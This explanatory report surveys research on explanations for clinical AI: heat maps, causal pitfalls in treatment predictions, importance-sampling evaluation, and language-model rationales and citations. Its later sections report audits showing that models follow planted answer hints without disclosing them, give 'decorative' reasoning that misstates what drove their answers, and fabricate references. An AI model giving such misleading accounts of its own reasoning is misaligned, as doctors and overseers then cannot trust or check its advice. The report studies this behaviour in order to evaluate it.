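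Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points.

| | Model's rating alone | Rating with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model caused a loss of 11 points, far more than the accurate model's benefit. The heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval: 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The maps may have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not make up the full loss.

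Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, but the maps plainly showed colour on the bones. Jabbour says the difficulty is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Colour on a collarbone means little to a doctor who does not know that networks can learn to detect age from bones, or who assumes the software must have a valid basis for highlighting them. A developer looking for shortcuts the model had learned would have found the same maps very informative.

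The participants worked on written cases, and the bias was cruder than most that a hospital would encounter. A subtler bias would presumably be harder to notice, so the crudeness of this one is no reason to think the result too pessimistic. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, add that the participants also recommended treatments based on their diagnoses, so a biased rating could influence a prescription even if the software did not recommend a drug.

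### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and a brain tumour

The clinicians in Jabbour's study were generalists. For *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada for a task in their own specialty. Each participant read up to 25 brain scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive type, or a lower-grade glioma. The answer affects whether surgeons operate aggressively, take a biopsy or wait.

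The researchers chose their explanation method more carefully than most, comparing 16 and picking SmoothGrad because it matched the model's behaviour best. For each scan, the doctor gave an opinion alone and could revise it after seeing the AI's answer, then again after seeing the heat map. Average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the heat map added. Only the first increase was statistically significant (p = 0.35 for the second).

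The AI alone was right on 88.0% of the scans, so doctors using it were about as accurate as if they had copied its answers. An explanation that helped them recognise its mistakes should have raised their accuracy above that.

The heat maps led doctors to change their minds in only 13 of the 759 decisions, nine times correctly and four times incorrectly. The AI was wrong in 89 decisions. Doctors made the same mistake in 39 of these before they saw its answer, in 47 after they saw it, and in 46 after they also saw the heat map. Because the maps changed so few decisions, the study cannot rule out a small benefit. Doctors also always saw the heat map last, after committing themselves twice, which may have made the maps look less useful than they are.

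Jin and colleagues attribute the result to the maps' lack of reasons and descriptions of clinical features. A doctor could see that a region mattered but not why it suggested a glioblastoma. Doctors' opinions of the maps also did not reliably indicate whether the AI was right. When doctors rated from 0 to 10 how well a map fitted their own judgement, one map for a scan the AI had graded correctly scored 3.1, and one for a scan it had graded incorrectly scored 4.1.

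Two-thirds of the neurosurgeons asked to see the explanation maps on fewer than 30% of scans, and five never asked. They were more likely to ask when they disagreed with the AI. This is a sensible use of time, but it means that mistakes the doctor and the AI share are less likely to be examined.

### What 51 imaging studies found

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed research up to November 2025 to find out which explanation methods make a difference to clinicians who read medical images. The table shows the studies that explicitly measured each outcome.

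| Outcome | Studies measuring it | Studies reporting a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Clinicians trusted the system more | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions improved | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians found the explanation useful in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Clinicians avoided following wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The encouraging results near the top of the table rest largely on clinicians' self-reports. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood an explanation better than they did. More trust is also a doubtful benefit if the advice may be wrong. Very few researchers measured the outcome in the last row, which matters most for catching bad recommendations. Of the six studies that did, two found that explanations worsened it, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

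The evidence for improved diagnosis is weaker than it appears from the count of 23 out of 34 studies. Some of those studies compared doctors who had both AI and explanations with doctors who had neither, so the improvement may have come from the AI's answer. The neurosurgeon study is among the 23, although its heat maps added almost nothing. About 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias, and about two-thirds involved ten or fewer clinicians.

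Feature attributions, including heat maps, appeared in 37 of the 51 studies and performed worst in the more rigorous studies. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the researchers added detail to the explanations. In another, 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM maps while treating real patients during the COVID-19 pandemic and did not change their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists, which they excluded because people, not software, had drawn the explanations. Heat maps did not stop those radiologists from following incorrect suggestions.

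*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a more positive result. In an experiment with 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists, the internal and emergency physicians did better with correct advice that was explained. The radiologists were already accurate on most cases and had little room to improve. But this does not show that explanations help physicians reject incorrect advice.

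The review's most hopeful finding is about explanations by example, such as counterfactuals and similar cases. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these lead clinicians to compare possibilities, whereas a heat map only gives them something to look at. Their strongest evidence is a randomised experiment by Mertes and colleagues, in which 118 people saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of attribution. The counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, so the experiment is an odd choice of main evidence for a review of how clinicians respond, and satisfaction with an explanation doesn't show that someone would catch an error.

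The only two studies that found a safety benefit are small, and both are by Cabitza and colleagues. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, 10 clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single verdict. Both studies changed how the software presented its advice, so the benefit may have come from making clinicians think before accepting an answer rather than from insight into the model.

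Explanations based on clinical concepts also look promising. They describe an image in terms doctors already use, such as whether a fetal scan shows the right anatomical landmarks. In one study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged such explanations useful about three-quarters of the time. In another, ten radiologists reading prostate scans rated feature attributions poorly, mainly because the attributions marked the wrong places. A companion study found that attributions did not help radiologists detect lesions more accurately. In a further study, seven radiologists did better with interactive explanations based on concepts. These studies differed in other ways too, and nobody has compared the methods directly on a large scale.

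None of the 51 studies measured whether patients did better, and nearly all were about diagnosis. There is little sign that attributions help more when doctors choose a dose. Nagendran and colleagues found that showing intensive-care doctors which features mattered, along with the AI's suggested dose, influenced their prescriptions no more than showing the dose alone.

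## Predicted outcomes and uncertainty for each treatment option

A doctor may care more about what would happen to her patient on a recommended dose, and on the alternatives, than about an explanation of how the software arrived at that dose. A system could show, for instance, that 12% of similar patients died on one vasopressor and 19% died on fluids alone, with the uncertainty of each figure. This kind of output is the closest to the purpose of treatment, and a model can produce it even if nobody can interpret how the model works. But it requires predicting what each treatment would cause, which is harder to do from hospital records than it looks.

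### A hundred similar patients

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a system that makes such predictions for sepsis. It considers twelve plans, which combine four options for fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics to remove it) with three for vasopressors (none, one, or several). Unlike the AI Clinician, it can therefore recommend taking fluid off. It works as follows:

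1. The researchers divided intensive-care records into four-hour steps, altered or hid some of the values, and trained a neural network to restore the originals. To do this, the network has to learn which measurements go together. It represents each patient at each step as a list of numbers, and similar patients get similar lists.
2. For a new patient, the program finds the 100 past cases with the most similar lists. It searches among patients with a comparable SOFA score, a standard measure of how badly the organs are failing.
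3. It sorts those 100 cases by the plan they received over the next four hours, and calculates what share of each group died in hospital. It recommends the plan with the lowest share.

The network selects similar patients by a process a doctor cannot follow, but the death rates come from simple counts of real patients. These counts can be very small, since 100 cases spread over twelve plans average about eight per plan, and most cases fall under the common plans.

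The program calculates a death rate for every plan it has cases for, but a display can leave the rates out. One version that physicians saw in a randomised experiment showed a single plan, with its risk of death described as low compared with other treatments.

### When the sicker patients get the drug

Most medical prediction models estimate what will happen to a patient under the care that similar patients received, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen with and without it. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) shows how different the answers can be. A New Zealand model, built from the records of more than 400,000 people, predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. For one woman who smokes and takes drugs for high blood pressure, it predicts 11%. Changing only the entry for the drugs from yes to no lowers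 the prediction to 8%.

Stopping her drugs on that basis would be a mistake. Doctors probably prescribed them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk of disease but is not included in the model. A factor that affects both the treatment people receive and their outcomes is called a confounder, and the distortion it causes is called confounding.

An invented example with 200 patients shows how confounding can make a helpful drug look harmful. Doctors gave the drug to most of the severely ill patients and few of the others.

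| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Less ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Patients in both severity groups did better with the drug, even though the bottom row makes it appear to nearly double the risk of death. If severity is the only confounder, we would expect 45 deaths if all 200 patients had received the drug and 60 if none had.

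Developers cannot avoid the problem by using only treated patients or by ignoring treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, was developed without accounting for statins that people began taking during the study. Some people's risk without statins may therefore look low because similar people later took them, much as asthma seemed to protect people with pneumonia.

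The sepsis model compares patients who were similar at the time of treatment, which accounts for recorded confounders. As with the asthma treatment list, nobody can verify the assumption that the record contains every confounder. *Precision psychiatry*, a commentary on prediction models, calls such assumptions untestable.

Researchers can sometimes check an estimate from patient records against trial results. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2023), by Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, used records from a Boston hospital to estimate whether adding albumin, a blood protein, to ordinary fluids saves lives in sepsis. Pooled trials had found no average effect. In the records, patients given albumin had more organ failure, and 80% of them also received vasopressors, compared with 42% of the others. After adjusting for a thorough list of confounders with flexible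 statistical models, the researchers also found no effect. Leaving out laboratory and other biological measurements produced a sizeable error. So did counting patients as treated if they received albumin at any time in the first three days, because patients had to survive long enough to get it. Without the trials, it would have been hard to tell which analysis to believe.

### Estimating a policy's value from old records

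Before trying a system on patients, a hospital would want to know whether patients would do better if doctors followed its advice. The records contain only the outcomes of treatments that doctors chose themselves. The usual solution is weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the system would have.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain how to calculate the weights. For each decision, researchers divide the probability that the system would choose the treatment the patient received by the probability that doctors would choose it. They then multiply these ratios over all of the patient's decisions:

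w = (system's probability ÷ doctors' probability) for decision 1 × the same ratio for decision 2 × …

The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the outcomes:

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here R is a patient's outcome, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death. A system that always recommends one treatment gives all the others a probability of zero, so a single disagreement would remove a patient from the calculation. Researchers often avoid this by assuming that the system occasionally picks another treatment. In the following example with three patients and two treatments, the system chooses its preferred treatment 90% of the time.

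| Patient | First decision | Second decision | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Doctor agreed: 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 | Doctor agreed: 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 | 8.1 | Survived |
| B | Doctor agreed: 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 | Doctor disagreed: 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 | 0.225 | Died |
| C | Doctor disagreed: 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | Doctor disagreed: 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 | 0.025 | Survived |

The estimated survival rate under the system's policy is (8.1 + 0.025) / 8.35, or 97%. If patient A had died, the estimate would have been 0.3%. The estimate depends almost entirely on patient A because only patient A received the treatments the system would have chosen.

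Researchers measure this problem with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example it is about 1.06, so the three patients provide about as much information as one. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 for one learned policy tested on real data from 500 patients.

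Long stays make the problem worse, because each extra decision is another chance for the policy and the doctors to disagree. Gottesman and colleagues studied sepsis patients with up to 20 decisions each. They used several versions of the method to compare a learned policy with doctors' actual treatment, random treatment and no treatment, but the estimates overlapped too much for firm conclusions about which was best. Using the learned model to estimate its own policy's results gave steadier but implausibly optimistic answers. It valued the policy at about 70, although they calculated that a policy under which nobody died would score about 50.

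The method can also favour a dangerous policy. Suppose a system recommends no treatment for critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so those who died despite treatment get weights close to zero and their deaths barely affect the estimate. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives this as a reason not to use such estimates at all. It may help explain why Jeter and colleagues found that giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' actual treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method does not favour the least sick patients, but agreed that little can be inferred where the doctors and the system differ, which is where the advice would change a patient's care.

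### A gain overall, but not in the harder cases

Sivaraman and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to evaluate their system on 6,928 patients held out from training. Their scoring rule added 15 points if a patient survived to discharge and subtracted 15 if the patient died, with much smaller adjustments for changes in the SOFA score. They took the rule from the 2021 study that had declined to use this kind of evaluation.

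Overall, the system's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). The researchers then looked at patients who met one of four definitions of a complex case for at least a fifth of their stay.

| Patients | Number | System's score minus doctors' score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,928 | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |
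| Many plausible plans | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| Widely varying plausible plans | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |

The intervals for the negative figures all include zero, so they don't show that the system was worse than the doctors. But its advantage was significantly smaller for patients whose plausible plans varied widely, and for those with many abnormal results, than for everyone else. These are the patients for whom a doctor would most want a second opinion. By the system's own assessment, two in five patients had plausible plans that varied widely.

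The overall gain is also somewhat suspect. It is about a tenth of the 30-point gap between surviving and dying, so if it came entirely from preventing deaths, it would mean very roughly ten fewer deaths per hundred patients. That would be extraordinary for a system that agreed with the doctors 90.5% of the time on vasopressors and 67.6% on fluids. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation among patients but not for confounding. The researchers call their mortality estimates an imperfect proxy for whether patients would survive on a given plan.

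A system's apparent advantage over doctors can shrink when outcomes are adjusted for patients' initial condition. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) describes a system trained to choose drugs that prevent clots, using data from 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry. Importance sampling left an effective sample size of only 0.21% of the patients, so Rhee estimated the policy's value with a second model instead. The system's choices appeared to score 0.0101 points higher than the doctors' (p = 0.0002). But the score depended largely on how disabled patients were after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. When Rhee scored patients by how much better or worse they did than their condition on arrival predicted, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant (p = 0.29).

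The E-value, a standard check, had given no warning. It measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee's first result had an E-value of 18, which looks very reassuring, but the check does not detect confounding that comes in through the score. Other results look fragile even by this test. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses a 2025 study of when to start the vasopressor vasopressin, which projected that following its model would cut the odds of death by 19%. The guide uses an E-value of 1.46 as its example. At that value, a hidden factor that made both the drug and the outcome about one and a half times as likely could account for the effect.

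### Calibration and prediction ranges

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Of 200 patients with a predicted 10% risk of death, about 20 would die. Calibration matters to a doctor who compares a risk with a treatment threshold, because a model can rank patients correctly even when every risk it predicts is double the true one. Sivaraman and colleagues report that their model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor 74% of the time. This figure measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, but the doctor needs to rank treatments for one patient.

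Good calibration does not rule out confounding. In the invented example, a model that predicted a 33% risk with the drug and 18% without it would be perfectly calibrated but would still lead doctors to withhold a drug that saves lives.

Calibration is also hard to check once doctors start using a model, as Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. If a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall and doctors prevent it, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A prediction can also contribute to a bad outcome. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model predicts 9% for a group of transplant patients. Those patients die without ECMO, and after developers retrain the model on the new records, it may predict 0%.

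A prediction range shows how far an estimate could be off because it comes from few patients. If one of ten similar patients died on a plan, the best estimate of the risk is 10%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A doctor who sees that range beside another plan's 15% would know that the data give little basis for telling the two risks apart. More patients would narrow the range, but the estimate can still be wrong. In the invented example, the drug would still look harmful with 20,000 patients instead of 200, and the range would be narrow.

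Uncertainty comes from how a model is trained as well as from patients. Gottesman and colleagues trained a simple sepsis treatment policy five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the program that grouped patients into states. The later four policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. A doctor who saw one recommendation would not know that another run might have produced a different one, unless the display showed how often the runs agreed.

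### Declining to advise and flagging missing data

A system can also withhold an estimate when it has too little data. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, which used the same sepsis model, showed no estimate for a plan if fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received it. Ten patients is still a small sample, as the range of 0.3% to 45% shows. Such a rule would have blocked the AI Clinician's rarely used 848 ml dose, but it also blocks good treatments that doctors rarely use.

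Missing data are a more ordinary problem. In the albumin study, a quarter of patients had no lactate result. For its main analyses, the team filled gaps in numerical data with the median, the middle value among the other patients. In Rhee's data, a score for stroke severity after 24 hours was missing for about 80% of patients, and the program set the missing part of the reward to zero. Researchers commonly handle gaps in these ways, but a doctor at the bedside should know that the software has filled in a typical lactate for her patient. The display could show this, along with whether the advice would change if the true value were high.

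Each of these displays helps with some of the five checks.

| What the screen shows | Check it supports | What the doctor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome for each plan | Right options; right goal, if the screen names the outcome | Whether this outcome matters most to the patient, and whether a treatment is missing |
| Range, and number of similar patients | Credible benefit | Whether confounding explains the difference |
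| No estimate when too few patients had the plan | Credible benefit; right patient | Whether an uncommon plan might still be best |
| Features that make the patient unusual | Right patient | Whether those features affect the treatment |
| Missing or assumed inputs | Right inputs | Whether the recorded values are correct |

### How critical care doctors used the predictions

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* gives the most detailed account of how doctors respond to this kind of information. The researchers followed six critical care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while treating four complex sepsis cases on screen. Each doctor had a different AI display for three of the cases and none for the fourth.

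Some doctors used the predicted risks as intended, to choose between plans they were already considering. One said that seeing a better chance of survival made it easier to give diuretics to a patient on vasopressors, which had felt bold. Others objected to the choice of outcome. They thought less about the risk of death than about getting the patient off vasopressors, and would have preferred a prediction of that. They could check whether the tool had the right goal because the display named the outcome it was predicting.

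Doctors also paid attention to what their colleagues had done. One wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, saw that "pretty much nobody did that", and looked for another way to treat the excess fluid. Showing colleagues' choices can prevent a mistake, but a common treatment is not necessarily a good one. Merely naming a treatment also affected whether doctors considered it. In one case, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics considered them, compared with one of the six who had no AI.

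Flagging a patient's unusual features prompted some of the doctors' most careful checking. For one patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw this went back to the notes, found that a recent scan showed no current disease, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid, which was the opposite of what the model would have recommended.

When the system had too few similar patients to give an estimate, doctors tended to see this as unhelpful rather than as a fair reflection of the data. One complained that it "never really provided an answer". They were happier to learn that two plans had no significant difference in risk, and some took this as permission to do what they usually did. They may have misread the result, because with ten or twenty patients on each plan, even a large difference in deaths could easily fail to reach significance.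 "No difference found" often means only that there were too few patients to detect one. Showing the range of uncertainty around each plan's estimated risk would make this clearer.

The study had only five or six doctors for each combination of case and display, and did not measure whether their decisions improved. Larger experiments on showing uncertainty are rare. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each and found only two that tested the effect of telling clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, this information improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI expressed high certainty, possibly because they stopped checking. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not less experienced clinicians.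 Only three of the 45 studies concerned prescribing drugs.

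## Reasons and citations written by language models

A language model can write almost everything a clinician might want to know about a recommendation. For a patient with an infected leg, it can name an antibiotic and a dose, point to the facts in the record that favour them, describe what the drug should achieve, compare it with two alternatives and link to a guideline. A list of rules or a predicted risk provides only some of this information.

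A language model may give its reasons in a rationale, which is a short justification of the advice, or in a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written on the way to the answer. The model produces both one word or part of a word at a time, each based on the text so far. A rationale written after the recommendation therefore cannot have influenced it. Reasoning written before the recommendation can influence it, but the model may also get its answer directly from the facts of the case. The doctor may not see the original reasoning. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that some products hide it, show a summary written by a smaller model, or display only a label such as "analysing".

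Suppose a model recommends "half the usual dose, because her kidneys are failing". The doctor can check the patient's record to see whether her kidneys are failing. The explanation also implies that the model halved the dose because of her kidneys. Faithfulness concerns only this second claim, which the doctor cannot check by reading the explanation.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found that the model relied partly on something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it had done the addition, however, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 papers on step-by-step reasoning. Of the 35 about medical AI, 14 treated the written reasoning as an account of how the model had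 reached its answer.

### Changing a fact to see whether the answer changes

Outside researchers usually cannot inspect a commercial model's calculations, so they test its stated reasons indirectly. They remove or alter a fact, or edit the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes. Three medical audits from 2026 did this with exam-style questions, many of them from MedQA, a collection modelled on the American medical licensing exam.

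Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 MedQA questions. The models gave up to five reasons for each answer and quoted the words in the question that each reason relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, so they think many of the reasons probably had not produced the answers. They also report that blacking out text corrected wrong answers more often than it made correct answers wrong, but this comparison is weak. ChatGPT-5, for example, had given only eight wrong answers, and the overall accuracy of all three models fell slightly.

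The same researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that omitted the hint would have seen a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.

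In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 MedQA questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone, and cited both the facial features and the heart defect. The answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the facial features from the question, but changed when they removed the heart defect. Across all six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

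That share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). The researchers suspect that models reach many correct answers by a shortcut and justify them afterwards. Alternatively, easy questions may contain several clues to the right answer, so removing one makes little difference. The share was also higher on hard questions, which fits either explanation.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, both removed and altered facts. In questions from four medical collections, they changed "acute" to "chronic", "reports fever" to "does not report fever", or the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of cases, the new reasoning did not mention the changed fact and the answer stayed the same. For example, when asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about acute mountain sickness and named the drug for that.

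They could measure this only in the 11 models whose reasoning they had saved, all small by current standards. They also deleted or altered steps in the reasoning of 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had each model continue from the edited version. For 11 of the 14, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

A passage that a model cites may have contributed to its answer even if the answer stays the same when that passage is removed. A doctor who suspects meningitis might cite a patient's fever, stiff neck and pain in bright light, and would still suspect it if any one of them were missing. By the standard of these audits, none of her three reasons would count, although together they produced her suspicion. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one passage at a time misses reasons that work in combination.

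Changing a fact in a question does not always require a new answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the questions that Xu and colleagues had edited and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The stronger evidence in the audit is that the reasoning mentioned the new fact only 10.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the answer, and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what drove the answer.

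Researchers can also misinterpret a changed answer. Barez and colleagues note that reasoning with a step removed may be unlike anything the model would write on its own, so the answer may change because the text is odd rather than because the step mattered.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) criticize the hint tests, arguing that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate about everything it includes. They gave three small models general-knowledge questions with hints, and the usual test classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. Other tests often gave different results. For one model, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed up to 60% of the answers, so the reasoning had evidently contributed to them. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could influence an answer partly through reasoning that never mentioned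 it.

The researchers then generated many explanations for each question. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or data tags. A doctor normally sees one explanation, so it helps her little that another attempt might have been more complete.

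Results also depend on the scoring method, so any single "faithfulness rate" deserves caution. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledged one type of social-pressure hint 53.9% of the time according to one method and 97.3% according to another.

These results mean that a doctor cannot tell from the text which facts the advice depends on, though they don't show that the stated reasons are medically wrong. If she needs to know whether a dose depends on kidney function, she can test a counterfactual by changing that value and asking again. She should ask several times with each value, because the same model can answer the same question differently. When Bolla and colleagues repeated each question ten times, the models' answers agreed between 73% and 96% of the time on average.

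### How an unfaithful reason can still help

Suppose a model advises a reduced dose of a blood thinner, with a rationale that cites the patient's age (84), her weight (55 kg), and a guideline that reduces the dose for people over 80 who weigh less than 60 kg. The doctor can look up all of this. If it is true and nothing else about the patient makes the dose unsuitable, the doctor has good grounds for prescribing it, even if the model copied the dose from a similar case and added the reasons afterwards. Barez and colleagues discuss this view and accept that such an explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis.

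It is difficult for the doctor to confirm that there is no reason against the dose. A rationale lists points in favour of the advice, and checking them will not reveal that the patient also takes a drug that interacts with the blood thinner, so the doctor has to find that in the record herself. She also cannot look up whether "the benefit outweighs the risk of bleeding", because that depends partly on what the patient wants.

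Unfaithful reasons can also hide systematic errors. If a model recommends too little treatment for women, it could still give a sound textbook reason in each case, and the fault would appear only when someone compared many patients. To investigate such a fault, researchers need to know what drives the model's advice, and a plausible rationale might delay them.

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should not have models give users reasons at all. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make software appear to think, and that people who also believe it knows more than they do will defer to it. Their argument is conceptual, and a doctor who sees only a drug and a dose has even less to check. It might be better to keep the checkable content, such as the patient's details and the supporting passages from a guideline, and drop the narrative.

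### Whether citations support the claims

A citation gives the doctor something to check outside the model, if the source exists. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports on model-generated references for neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Of the references from a GPT model, 27% were fabricated, as were 50% of those from Grok, including trials and guideline updates that never existed. Many of the fabrications had plausible authors, journals and page numbers.

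*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) estimates that it takes two to five minutes to find a paper from its author and year and confirm that it supports the claim. A program can look up a PubMed number, which identifies a single paper in the main medical database, in under ten seconds, but models seem to do worst with these numbers. *Med-V1* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 40 medical questions, with citations in seven styles. Both models made the fewest supported claims when they had to cite papers directly by PubMed number or DOI, the equivalent identifier used by publishers, and the most with ordinary journal-style references.

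Developers can reduce the problem by retrieving real documents and giving them to the model. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models this way on 222 computer-written questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model received relevant sections of the guidelines and had to follow every clinical claim with an exact quotation. A program checked whether the quotation was in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it supported the claim. The table shows five of the models.

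| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by the quotation shown | Claims fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

GPT-5-mini had the best result of all 14, but more than a fifth of its claims lacked full support. Most of these claims had quotations that supported only part of them. For instance, a quotation might include the recommended drug but not the dose that the model stated. The scoring was also strict, because each quotation counted only for the sentence just before it.

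For the last column, the researchers searched the same guideline sections for passages that did support the claims, and found such passages for nearly half of all Claude Opus 5's claims. The guidelines supported most of its answers, but a doctor would often have had to find the right passage herself, even though the quotations were meant to save her that work.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers had based every question on a passage in the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues also describe SourceCheckup, an earlier audit of the web pages that models cite when answering medical questions. It found that half or more of the responses lacked full support from the pages they cited. Even a perfect quotation shows only what the guideline recommends, so the doctor still has to judge whether the recommendation applies to her patient and fits what the patient wants.

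### A radiology experiment on three ways to present advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written reasoning helps doctors. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

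| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the top choice | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than those who saw either of the other formats. But they also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. However, this analysis excluded the cases where the advice varied most, and radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format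 in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes. It is therefore unclear how much the reasoning itself helped.

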